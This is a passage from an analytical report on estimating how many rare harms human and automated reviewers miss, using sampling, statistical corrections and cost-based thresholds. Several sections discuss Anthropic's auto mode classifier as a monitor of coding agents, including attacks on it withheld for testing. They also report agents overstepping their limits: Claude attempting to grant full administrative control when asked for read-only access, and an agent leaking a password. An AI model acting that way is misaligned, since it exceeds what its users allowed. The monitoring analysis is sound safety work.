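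The unseen cases should come from different scenarios, not just be variations on the cases used in development. The clinical-note researchers therefore kept whole consultations out of their prompt searches. Apollo Research also withheld some of its attacks on auto mode from Anthropic. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the withheld attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

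Results for human reviewers are the hardest to borrow from another study. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* collects published figures for the share of omissions that human readers catch, which range from about 25% to 92%. The physicians mentioned earlier, who had no source document, are at the low end. Clinicians who had a source document caught about 50% in one study, and radiologists looking for missing words in reports caught between 42% and 92%, depending on the person. A developer free to choose among these figures could make almost any automated reviewer look better or worse than people.

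People should review the same cases as the software, at their normal pace and with severe cases mixed into ordinary work, because they miss a larger share of severe cases when those cases are rare. If one item in 100 were severe, a test with 100 severe cases would require 10,000 reviews, or about 83 hours of work at 30 seconds each. If the reviewers missed 30 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for their miss rate would run from about 22% to 40%, which is narrow enough to show that software missing 10% of the same cases does better.

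## How can anyone count the harms that no reviewer flagged?

The reviewer in the first worked example let through about 995,900 items, 10 of them severe, so a random audit of 10,000 would find 0.1 severe items on average. An auditor would have to read about 258,000 items for a 95% chance of finding even one severe item. At 30 seconds an item, that would take about 2,150 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

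Even then, the auditor would know little about the miss rate. Suppose the auditor finds three severe items in the 258,000 reviews. Those reviews cover about a quarter of the pool, so the best estimate is 12 misses in total, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 30. Since the automated reviewer caught 90 severe items, its recall could be anywhere from 75% to 96%.

Cheaper methods exist, but each depends on an assumption about items that nobody read.

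### What checking the flags leaves out

Companies often check only what their reviewer flagged. In the example, people would check about 4,090 flags and confirm 90, which gives the precision. But recall is 90 / (90 + misses), and checking flags doesn't reveal the number of misses. Recall would be 90% with 10 misses and 9% with 910, but the flagged items would look the same in both cases.

Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. It arises when a test's result affects whether anyone checks the patient's true condition. If doctors biopsy only patients with suspicious scans, almost every confirmed cancer will be in a patient with a suspicious scan. The scan will then seem to detect nearly all cancers, even if it misses many.

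Checking a sample of unflagged items helps only if the calculation accounts for the fraction checked. Suppose a company's automated review flags 90 severe items and misses 10, so its true recall is 90%. The company checks every flagged item and a random 1% of the unflagged ones, and finds one of the misses. Counting it as a single miss gives a recall of 90 out of 91, or 99%. But each sampled item represents 100 unflagged items, so the proper estimate is 100 misses and a recall of 47%, which is far too low in this case. The estimated number of misses is right on average over many samples, but about nine samples in ten would contain no severe items and give an estimated recall of 100%.

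### Sampling the unflagged pool

Lawyers have the same problem when they use software to find the documents that one side in a lawsuit must hand over. To check the software, they can read a random sample of the documents it rejected. This check, called an elusion test, estimates the elusion rate, which is the share of rejected documents that are relevant.

A low elusion rate, the share of rejected documents that are relevant, means high recall only if the software missed few relevant documents compared with the number it found. Suppose software picks out 5,000 relevant documents from a collection of 100,000, and lawyers find nothing relevant in a sample of 3,000 from the rest. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the rejected documents are relevant. That is at most 95 documents, so recall would be at least 98%.

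Suppose an auditor reads 3,000 items from the unflagged pool in the million-item example and again finds no severe ones. Up to 0.1% of the pool could still be severe, which here is nearly 1,000 items, so recall could be as low as 8%. Severe items are so rare in this example that even a reviewer that flagged nothing would have an elusion rate of only 0.01%, so the audit result that was strong evidence in the lawsuit is almost worthless here.

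Language models and similar software make it practical to check much larger samples. In *Counting the Uncounted*, Rafe and Das (2026) searched police accounts of Texas car crashes for mentions of pregnancy, which no US crash database records. A word search picked out 6,840 of 5,018,079 accounts. A model called Jev, which answers fixed questions with probabilities, then confirmed that 5,333 of these described a crash involving a pregnant person.

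To estimate how many accounts of pregnancy the word search had missed, the researchers had Jev read 499,306 of the other accounts, about one in ten. People also judged a sample of these accounts without seeing Jev's answers. After correcting for both kinds of error, the researchers estimated that 5,467 accounts documented a pregnancy (95% interval 5,306 to 5,577). The word search therefore seems to have missed very few.

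The estimate is 134 higher than the confirmed count. If all 134 were in the unflagged accounts, they would make up about one in 37,000 of them, so even a sample of half a million would contain only about 13.

### Looking where misses are more likely

An auditor can save work by reading more of the items that are likely to be harmful. Stratified sampling divides the pool into groups, such as items with scores just below the threshold and items with very low scores, and draws a random sample from each. Importance sampling gives each item its own chance of selection, usually based on a risk score. With either method, the auditor must correct for the uneven sampling by weighting each item, so that one with a 1-in-100 chance of selection counts as 100 items and one with a 1-in-2 chance counts as two.

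Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest does this every day. They measure the share of views that went to content breaking a given rule, so a post with a million views matters more than one with ten. In the version Pinterest uses, each post gets a sampling weight

*w* = *C* × (*s*ᵃ + *ε*)

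where *C* is the number of views that day, *s* is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, and *a* controls how strongly the sample favours risky posts. Pinterest sets *a* to 1. The small constant *ε* gives even the lowest-scoring posts some chance of selection. A post's chance of being drawn, *p*, is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. After labelling the sample, the researchers estimate

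prevalence = Σ(*C* × *Y* / *p*) / Σ(*C* / *p*)

where *Y* is 1 if the post breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and the sums cover the sampled posts. Dividing by *p* removes the effect of favouring risky posts. If two posts have equal views but one has ten times the risk score, it is about ten times as likely to enter the sample and counts about a tenth as much when it does.

Across three policy areas, sampling by both views and risk scores found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. The risk scores needn't be accurate for the method to work. When Dobi and colleagues made the scores much less informative in a simulation, the estimates stayed right on average but the confidence interval became 63% wider.

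Favouring risky posts too strongly makes the estimates less precise. In the same simulation, raising *a* from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed it a little more. At 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1, because violations with low scores rarely entered the sample, and when one did, it was weighted so heavily that it dominated the estimate.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine the two methods to estimate how often a classifier is wrong. They divide the items into groups and favour likely errors within each group:

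error rate = Σ *W*ⱼ × average of (*z* × *p* / *q*) in group *j*

Here *W*ⱼ is the group's share of all items, and *z* is 1 if the classifier was wrong and 0 if it was right. The ratio *p*/*q* is an item's chance of selection in a plain random draw from the group, divided by its actual chance.

On a collection of handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way gave about as precise an estimate as 900 chosen at random. On a proprietary dataset where the classifier was wrong 0.44% of the time, 500 labels were as useful as about 3,200 random ones. But the combined method wasn't always the best. In one test with 80 labels, it was only 2.2 times as efficient as random sampling, while importance sampling alone was 3.4 times as efficient. In another, on breast cancer data, the scores predicted the errors poorly, and importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling.

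Even the lowest error rate in these tests was over 400 times the rate of severe misses in the million-item example. If a ninefold reduction carried over to that example, the auditor would still have to read nearly 29,000 items, down from 258,000.

Reading the items with the highest risk scores might not be enough, because the worst misses may have low scores. Suppose the auditor reads the 10,000 unflagged items with the highest scores and finds eight of the ten severe ones. The auditor then reads 10,000 random items from the remaining 985,910 and finds no severe ones. By the rule of three, that remainder could still hold up to 296 severe items. Recall could therefore be as low as 23%, and the auditor can't show that the first 10,000 items contained most of the misses.

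Choosing where to look can also change which kinds of harm turn up, unless someone corrects for it. *High-Coverage Blind Spots in Online Abuse Monitoring* (Liu, 2026) compared two ways of choosing 25 social media accounts to monitor. The first list had the accounts with the largest number of abusive replies, and the second had those with the highest share of abusive replies. Only one account was on both lists. Attacks on people's identity made up 2% of the abuse on the first list and 18% on the second.

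### Correcting for a labeller's mistakes

Pinterest uses a language model to label its samples, between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each of three policy areas in the paper's examples. The model makes mistakes too. If the true prevalence is *θ*, the model's recall is *r* and its false-alarm rate is *f*, then

measured prevalence = *r* × *θ* + *f* × (1 − *θ*)

The first part counts the violations that the model recognises and the second counts harmless items that it wrongly labels as violations. Solving for *θ* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the researchers who published it in 1978:

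*θ* = (measured prevalence − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Suppose 100 of 100,000 items break a rule, a prevalence of 0.1%, and the model catches all of them. If its false-alarm rate is also 0.1%, it will wrongly flag about 100 of the others, so the measured prevalence will be 0.2%, twice the true figure. If the model catches only 90 of the 100, the measured prevalence is still 0.19%. Putting 0.19% into the formula with *r* = 90% and *f* = 0.1% gives the true prevalence of 0.1%.

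False alarms distort the measurement of rare harms much more than misses do. Dobi and colleagues tune their model mainly to avoid false alarms, as long as it still catches an acceptable share of the harms. They normally publish the uncorrected figure, but correct it once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

The correction works at a prevalence of 0.1%, but it fails for the severe misses in the million-item example, which make up only one in 100,000 unflagged items. A model with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 1,000 items in that pool and correctly flag at most 10. If the true rate were 0.101%, a correction that assumed 0.1% would give 20 misses instead of 10. Measuring the rate precisely enough to rule out that error would take about 38 million items known to be harmless.

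Having people check the 1,000 or so flags would be much easier, and would take about eight hours at 30 seconds each. If they judge correctly, this removes the false alarms, and the only remaining errors are the severe items that the model failed to flag.

To estimate how many harmful items neither the first reviewer nor the model caught, the company needs to know the model's recall on items the first reviewer missed, which may be much lower than its overall recall. Suppose the first reviewer catches 90 of 100 harmful items. The model catches 90% of harmful items in an ordinary test, but only half of those the first reviewer missed, because the same disguises fool both. It therefore finds 5 of the 10 misses. Correcting for a recall of 90% raises the estimate to 5.6 misses, so the first reviewer's recall appears to be 94% instead of 90%. If the model misses everything the first reviewer missed,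 it will find none of the 10, and the first reviewer's recall will appear to be 100%.

Dobi and colleagues reduce this problem by having people label a random part of the same daily sample, instead of relying only on a fixed test set. But when misses are as rare as one in 100,000, the labeled part will hardly ever include one.

### Estimating the total from two reviewers' overlap

Capture–recapture is a way to estimate how many harms were missed without reading everything that wasn't flagged. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

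With two reviewers instead of two catches, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of harmful items that each reviewer caught, and *m* is the number that both caught.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers can be used to check this method because every dangerous command was planted. The classifier blocked 937 and the testers refused 143, including 137 that the classifier also blocked. The formula gives 937 × 143 / 137, or about 978 dangerous commands in total. Together, the testers and the classifier stopped 943, so the method estimates that 35 got past both, compared with the true number of 110.

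The estimate is too low because the formula assumes that the reviewers' catches are independent, meaning that the classifier catches the same share of the commands people refused as of those they approved. But it blocked 96% of the refused commands and 88% of the approved ones, presumably because some commands looked more dangerous to both people and the classifier. If the catches had been independent, the overlap would have been about 127 commands instead of 137. Those ten extra shared catches were enough to make the formula undercount the misses by 75.

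The usual 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 947 to 1,008, which excludes the true figure of 1,053. The interval doesn't reveal the problem because its calculation accounts for chance but assumes independence.

The method can also fail completely for some kinds of harm. Suppose the experiment had included another 500 commands disguised so well that neither the testers nor the classifier stopped any of them. The three numbers in the formula would stay the same, so the estimate would still be 978. According to a 1995 review by Hook and Regal, which Rafe and Das cite, the two assumptions that fail most often are that the sources are independent and that every case is equally easy to catch.

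The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers are good at finding different things, because they will then share few catches. False alarms inflate it too, so someone has to confirm each flag first. But two reviewers probably miss the same harms more often than they complement each other, particularly if both are language models with similar training. In that case the estimate is best read as a minimum. A company could get a more accurate estimate by pairing reviewers that work very differently, such as a language model and a person who knows the project.

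### Waiting for harm to come to light

Some missed harms are discovered later without an audit of the unflagged cases, as interval cancers are, but often nobody has collected the outcomes. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, point out that clinics adopted AI note-taking software quickly although its safety is still unclear. They say researchers need to compare patients' clinical outcomes when doctors use the software with outcomes when doctors take notes in other ways.

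People affected by an error sometimes notice it themselves. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British family doctors, cites American data in which one in five patients who read their medical notes reported a mistake, and 40% of those patients considered it serious. Patients can spot some errors better than any reviewer because they know which drugs they take and what they are allergic to. But a patient who never reads the note can't report its mistakes, and few patients could tell that a doctor's finding was missing.

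User reports have similar gaps on social media. At Pinterest, the measured prevalence of violations correlates only weakly with the number of confirmed user reports. Dobi and colleagues explain that many harms go unreported, that some users don't report content they were looking for, and that the rarest categories attract too few reports to show a trend. Reports are also a poor measure of how many people saw the content, because a thousand may scroll past it before one complains.

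Official incident records can be even less complete. Rafe and Das review studies that compared police records of road injuries with other sources. In Scotland, police had no record of 45% of the road casualties admitted to hospital. In Hyderabad, only 2.3% of non-fatal road injuries treated in outpatient clinics were reported to the police.

Their own study illustrates what a careful audit can't find. They used birth statistics to estimate how many pregnant drivers to expect in Texas crashes, but the police accounts mentioned only about 3% of that number in any year. Having Jev read the unflagged accounts could recover pregnancies that the word search had missed, but not those that no officer had written down.

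The missing cases weren't random, either. Pregnancy was far more likely to be documented if the driver was injured. But Rafe and Das cite research by Viano and Parenteau that found the pregnant woman wasn't seriously hurt in 83% of crashes that killed a fetus. Records made mainly when someone is visibly injured will therefore miss many of the most serious outcomes.

The comparison with birth statistics did at least show how incomplete the records were. A social media company could similarly ask a random sample of users whether they had received a threat, then compare the answers with the number of threats its reviewers caught. Users might misremember or define a threat differently, but the survey's errors would probably differ from the software's.

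### When clinicians and software disagree

All of these methods need someone to decide which items are harmful. People and software examining the same material can disagree widely about this.

Bergman and colleagues work at a company that sells AI note-taking software. In a 2026 preprint, they report testing its product on 385 consultations in five countries. Clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the AI-written notes, and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4%. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results.

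If the clinicians were right, about three-quarters of the automated reviewer's flags were false alarms, even assuming that it flagged every note they did. If the automated reviewer was right, the clinicians missed about three-quarters of the faulty notes. The Rogan–Gladen correction shows that the published figures fit either story. The recall and false-alarm rates in this table are invented:

| | Clinicians' recall | Clinicians' false-alarm rate | Software's recall | Software's false-alarm rate | Corrected error rates |
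|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians miss most errors | 25% | 0% | 90% | 3% | 24.8% and 24.6% |
| Software raises many false alarms | 80% | 1% | 90% | 20% | 6.6% and 6.3% |

In each row, the clinicians' and the software's corrected figures are nearly the same, but the two rows differ by a factor of almost four. The true figure could also lie between them.

The clinicians and the software may also have counted different things as errors. Fox and colleagues measured how much this can change the count in their own study of three commercial products. They gave a language model the same 1,295 possible errors twice, with the same notes and transcripts. When they told it to reject any that it could defensibly reject, it confirmed 9.3%. When they told it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it confirmed 79.0%. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from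 27.8% to 96.5%.

Changing the model mattered too, though less. Under the strict instruction, a model from another company confirmed 17.8% of the possible errors and found at least one in 54.8% of the notes. A fourfold gap like the one in Bergman and colleagues' preprint could therefore come from different standards, even if the clinicians and the software each found everything they were looking for.

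There is some evidence that unaided clinicians overlook real errors. Fox and colleagues showed two clinicians, one of whom co-wrote the study, a mix of errors that the strict models had confirmed and possible errors they had rejected, without saying which were which. The clinicians judged all 13 rejected errors to be genuine, so people may accept many more errors when somebody points them out than they would find by themselves.

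But the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they judged, and the models had first rated as important the 13 items they later rejected. Neither test included a deliberately false accusation, so the results can't show how readily the clinicians would have agreed with one.

Asking more clinicians doesn't necessarily settle the question. Fox and colleagues cite another study in which ten clinicians judged whether possible errors in medical notes were genuine. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect, so any one clinician's verdict would have been a weak ground truth.

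A majority vote is more stable than a single reviewer's judgment. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), three physicians judged AI answers to questions about health records. They agreed only moderately (kappa 0.57), but an LLM judge matched their majority verdict on 96.2% of the answers. This is good evidence that the judge can stand in for a panel of physicians on this task, though it doesn't show that the panel was right.

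### What could settle the disagreement

To find out whether 6.2% or 24.4% was closer to the truth, researchers could start with the notes that only the clinicians or only the software flagged. Other clinicians would judge these notes using the transcript and supporting evidence, without knowing who had flagged them. The set should also include some flags known to be wrong, to catch clinicians who agree with everything. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports a small version of this test on ten notes where two automated methods had reached opposite conclusions. A physician who didn't know which method had reached which conclusion agreed with the same method all ten times, although the physician was one of the paper's authors.

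Reviewing disagreements can't reveal errors that both the clinicians and the software missed. To estimate how many there are, researchers could plant errors in some of the notes and give them to both, along with notes that had been carefully checked and corrected. This would replace the invented recall and false-alarm rates in the table above with measured ones. If the clinicians caught about a quarter of the planted errors and the software rarely flagged a clean note, the answer would be close to 24.4%. If the software flagged a fifth of the clean notes, the answer would be close to 6.2%. The planted errors would have to resemble the ones the products make, or the correction would be wrong.

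Researchers would also have to agree in advance on what counts as an error. In Fox and colleagues' experiment, the strict models confirmed 4.3% of the complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the lenient one confirmed 88.5%. The gap came from different standards for whether the misplacement mattered, not from any dispute about where the text was, so checking against the transcript can't settle it.

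## How should false alarms be weighed against rare, costly misses?

The best threshold for a reviewer depends on what each kind of mistake costs.

### A threshold based on costs

Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a miss and *p* the probability that an item is harmful. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the item then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, because the flag is a mistake only if the item is harmless. Letting it through has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Flagging is cheaper when

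*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of this rule, under which it can be right to treat an item as harmful even when it is probably harmless. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

Suppose a false alarm takes one minute of a moderator's time, and a rude comment that gets through does as much harm as losing 20 minutes. The reviewer should then flag any comment with more than a 1/21 (about 4.8%) chance of being rude. For a comment with a 10% chance, the expected loss is 2 minutes if it gets through and 0.9 minutes if the reviewer flags it, so the reviewer should flag it.

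Now suppose a miss is as bad as losing a million minutes, or about eight years of full-time work. The threshold for flagging falls to about a one-in-a-million chance of harm. Letting through an item with a 0.1% chance of being harmful would lose an expected 1,000 minutes, while flagging it would take about one minute.

A reviewer that handles both minor and severe harms needs a separate threshold for each, so it has to estimate severity as well as probability. Accuracy does not account for severity. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that ranking classifiers by accuracy amounts to assuming that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

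Software may be poor at estimating severity, though. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an LLM judge rated 50.0% of a clinical AI's decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the clinical reference standard. Of the decisions the judge rated severe, 71% were less serious under the reference standard. A reviewer that overestimates severity in this way would set its thresholds too low and raise too many false alarms.

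### Where the rule breaks down

The rule works only if the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that about 5% of the items given a 5% probability of harm are harmful. Calibration is especially hard near zero. Suppose a classifier gives some items a probability of one in 10 million when the true figure is one in 10,000. A threshold of one in a million would let them through, at an expected loss of 100 minutes each. The error is only about 0.01 percentage points, so it would barely affect an average measure of calibration.

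Checking such small probabilities takes a lot of data. By the rule of three, a company would need about 3 million items, all confirmed harmless, to show that a group's true rate of harm is below one in a million. *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (2026) describes the same difficulty in medicine, where a model's probabilities can look stable after only a few events, before there is enough data to support a precise decision.

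Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. A simple correction reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but didn't change which items they flagged. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five models Hu ranked but missed 54% of the harmful items. Good average calibration therefore doesn't mean that a model catches most harm.

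Probabilities from a balanced test also need correcting before use. Elkan shows how to do this, assuming that only the prevalence changes:

new odds = old odds × (odds of harm in use / odds of harm in the test)

If half the test items were harmful and the model gives an item a 90% probability of being harmful, the odds are 9 to 1. If only one item in 10,000 is harmful in use, the odds for that item fall to 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. In the examples above, that is too low to flag a possible rude comment but far above the threshold for the million-minute harm.

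The rule also stops being useful if *M* has no limit. As *M* grows, the threshold approaches zero, and the reviewer flags everything that could conceivably cause a catastrophe. But blocking everything also does damage, for instance by stopping an engineer from repairing a hospital's computer system. A company therefore has to put a finite value on a catastrophe or use a rule that doesn't depend on small probabilities.

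Anthropic's auto mode bans some actions outright, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. The classifier is designed never to approve these "hard denies", so a user who wants to take a banned action must leave auto mode or run the command personally. The ban removes the need to weigh false alarms against misses for each command, but the classifier still has to recognise that a command would leak a secret.

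### What auto mode's second stage gains and loses

Auto mode's second stage cuts the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raises the miss rate on overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. Whether this is a good trade depends on how common dangerous actions are, a figure Anthropic's posts don't include.

Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous. The second stage avoids false alarms on 8.1% of the other 9,999, or about 810. It adds a 10.4% chance of missing the dangerous one, or about 0.1 misses. That is about 7,800 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. The same calculation gives very different results at other rates:

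| Dangerous actions | False alarms avoided per 10,000 actions | Extra misses per 10,000 actions | False alarms avoided per extra miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 802 | 10.4 | about 77 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 809 | 1.04 | about 780 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 810 | 0.104 | about 7,800 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 810 | 0.0104 | about 78,000 |

The last column also gives the break-even point. At one dangerous action in 10,000, the second stage is worth having if an average miss does less harm than 7,800 false alarms. According to Anthropic, a false alarm results in a single retry. If each retry wastes 30 seconds, 7,800 false alarms waste 65 hours.

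Most oversteps probably do less damage than that. But suppose 99 out of 100 missed actions take five hours each to repair, and the other destroys a database, a loss of 100,000 hours. The average loss per miss is then about 1,005 hours, and the second stage does more harm than good. This assumes the second stage adds misses at the same rate for mild and catastrophic actions. If it rarely lets catastrophic ones through, it could still be worthwhile.

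The 7,800 figure is rough even if the assumed prevalence is right, because it is based on about five extra misses in 52 test cases. The true ratio could plausibly be from about 4,000 to 25,000.

A strict reviewer's false alarms can also cause misses indirectly as they accumulate. Auto mode stops and asks the developer after 20 blocks in a session. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, that would happen after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%. Developers who are interrupted that often might switch the checks off, and then nothing would catch the dangerous actions.

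### Ways to combine a person and a machine

Suppose that a machine catches 90% of severe items and a person catches 60%, and that their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 severe items, the main arrangements would catch these numbers:

| Arrangement | Severe items caught | What the person reads |
|---|---|---|
| Either can block | 96 | Everything |
| Both must agree to block | 54 | Only the machine's flags |
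| The machine sends suspected cases to the person, who decides | 54 | Only the machine's flags |
| The person takes a category with 20 of the severe items | 84 | Everything in that category |

If either the person or the automated reviewer can block an item, a harmful item gets through only when both miss it. With miss rates of 10% and 40%, that happens 10% × 40% = 4% of the time if their misses are independent, so together they would catch 96% of harmful items. The true figure would probably be lower, because people and machines tend to miss some of the same items. This arrangement also blocks every harmless item that either reviewer flags by mistake, and the person has to read everything.

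When the machine selects what the person reads, overall recall is a product:

overall recall = machine's recall × person's recall on the items it sends

If the machine flags 90% of harmful items and the human reviewer recognizes 60% of those, together they catch 90% × 60% = 54%. Replacing the reviewer with a perfect expert would raise this only to 90%, because the expert would never see the 10% that the machine missed.

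A careless reviewer can also undo a classifier's correct decisions. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the classifier blocked 89% of them, and the testers refused only about 15% of the ones it blocked. If the testers had made the final decision on every command the classifier flagged, only 13% of the planted commands would have been stopped. That estimate is probably too low, since people should pay more attention to a command that comes with a warning.

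Too many false alarms can also lower recall. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 450 phishing emails and about 500 legitimate ones. If the team could check only 600 of these, chosen at random, it would reach about 286 of the phishing emails, and recall would drop from 90% to 57%.

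Giving people a whole category avoids the machine's misses there, but the result then depends more on how many harms those people catch. In the table, people catch 60% of their 20 items, which is worse than the machine would do. Specialists who catch 95% would raise the total caught from 84 to 91. The items also have to be sorted first, and Meta's experts can't review a novel product risk that the questionnaire has classified as routine.

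Some systems send people the items on which the machine is least confident, but this doesn't catch the errors it makes with high confidence. Hu simulated this approach by removing the least confident half of each model's decisions. Gemma-2-9B's error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, but OLMo-2-7B was still wrong on 24.7% of the remaining decisions. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, about three in ten answers were wrong even when the system answered only a tenth of cases.

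Statistical guarantees can hide poor performance on rare cases. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) examines a method that gives each item a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set includes the right one for, say, 90% of items. A system can meet that target while including the right label for 96% of items in the common class and under 1% in the rare class. Setting a separate target for each class raised the rare class's rate by an average of 61.7 percentage points across 15 datasets.

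Singh and colleagues also include the cost of human review and the mistakes reviewers make. In a simplified version that ignores reviewers' false alarms, sending an item to a person is better than letting it through when

*p* > *R* / (*h* × *M*)

where *R* is the cost of a review and *h* is the person's recall. If a review takes one minute and a miss costs 1,000 minutes, a person with 60% recall is worth consulting when the probability of harm is above one in 600. For a person with 15% recall, it would have to be above one in 150.

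Having several people review each item doesn't always reduce misses. If three independent reviewers each miss 30% of harmful items, a majority vote misses about 22%, but if each misses 60%, the vote misses about 65%. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this pattern in an experiment, where pooling people's judgments mostly lowered the miss rate, except when targets were rare and individuals already missed more than half of them.

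### Do people defer to the machine?

The calculations above assume that a person judges an item the same way whether or not a machine is involved. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who decided how to treat hospital patients with acute breathing problems. Each clinician first handled three cases without AI. In the next six, one group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the software withheld predictions likely to be wrong and displayed the message "the model defers to you".

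The table covers only the predictions the software flagged as likely to be wrong, so it doesn't show the overall effect of using AI. A miss here means failing to give a treatment the patient needed.

| | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI defers to the clinician | 55% | 42% | 41% |

The wrong predictions made clinicians perform worse, as expected. But clinicians also missed more cases when the AI gave no prediction, even though they had confirmed that a deferral didn't mean the patient was free of the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may have assumed it did anyway, or concentrated on the conditions for which the AI did give a prediction. Misses rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who hadn't used such tools before and by 2 points among those who had, though this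 comparison was exploratory.

The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the increase. The conditions were also common ones. Still, the result suggests that if a company measures its reviewers' recall without AI, that figure may not hold for cases that software hands over.

Other experiments are more encouraging. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI tool with 204 people checking whether court claims met seven legal requirements. With the tool, recall for invalid claims stayed the same or rose on six of the seven. People sometimes relied too much on the tool but still caught most of its mistakes.

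People may ignore good advice more often than they follow bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found this among American military cadets and the general public, and *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that reached a similar conclusion across many systems. Either habit can cause a miss, when a person accepts a wrong "safe" verdict or dismisses a correct alarm, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face attack.

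A person and an AI working together often do no better than the better of the two alone. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which such teams did worse on average, and offers a partial explanation. If the person and the AI rely on the same clue, their agreement adds little evidence, but the person may treat it as independent confirmation. In the paper's experiment, the stronger of two AI models did better alone than with a person.

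None of these experiments measured recall on harms as rare as one in 10,000. Many studies of software that refers cases to people don't measure how well those people perform. *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction* (2026), for example, counts how many severe cases its software would send for review but not how many the reviewers would then catch. MASAI is unusual because it followed patients long enough to count the cancers that the software and radiologists together missed.

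### The best case for each side

The best argument for automation is that it can check every post. Suppose a platform has a million posts, 100 of them severe, and its moderators can read 10,000. If they choose posts at random and catch 95% of the severe ones they read, they will find about one. Software that checks every post but catches only half of the severe ones will find 50. Comparing it with a careful expert is misleading if no expert would have read the post. Its performance also doesn't decline over the day, and it leaves experts more time for difficult cases.

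The best argument for human reviewers is that they have information the software lacks and can recognise a danger that no rule describes. For example, a developer knows whose computing job the agent is about to cancel. Software can be designed to detect cases the rules don't cover, and *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a moderation system that separates such "policy gaps" from ordinary hard decisions, but this only helps when the system detects the gap.

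People's mistakes also vary more than a classifier's. If someone finds a wording that a classifier always misses and posts it ten times, all ten posts get through. If ten moderators each review one of the posts, with an independent 30% chance of missing it, the chance that all ten get through is about six in a million, and the first moderator to catch one can warn the others. Real moderators share training and rules, so their mistakes are less independent than this, but an attacker still can't count on the same result every time.

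Automated review has the advantage when human reviewers would be rushed or absent, but human review is better when an informed person would read the item carefully.

### Making a miss less costly

A company can also reduce *M*, which helps both human and automated reviewers. Suppose deleting a database does a million times as much harm as a false alarm, but only 1,000 times as much if the company can restore it from a reliable backup. The backup then raises the threshold for flagging an action from about a one-in-a-million chance of deletion to about one in a thousand. The reviewer can raise fewer false alarms, and checking its calibration near the threshold takes thousands of items instead of millions.

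Limiting what an agent can do also reduces the damage from a miss. Anthropic describes a case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the attempt. If Claude's account had lacked permission to assign that role, the attempt would have done no damage even if auto mode had missed it.

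Delays and gradual releases can help in other settings. A company could hold bulk deletions for an hour so that someone can cancel them, or launch a new feature to 1% of its users first. If it finds a serious problem before expanding the launch, the problem will have reached at most about 1% of users. These precautions also slow down every harmless deletion and launch.

Undoing an action works only for some kinds of harm, and only if someone does it. Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS, a system that shows a coding agent what its command changed and leaves the agent to reverse any damage. The agent reversed changes in 66 of 102 tasks with hidden file damage. Of the 36 tasks in which it reversed nothing, 33 ended in harm. On the broader SABER benchmark, 21.2% of tasks ended in harm with YoloFS, slightly more than the 19.7% with no approval system, because the agent couldn't take back a password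 it had already sent.

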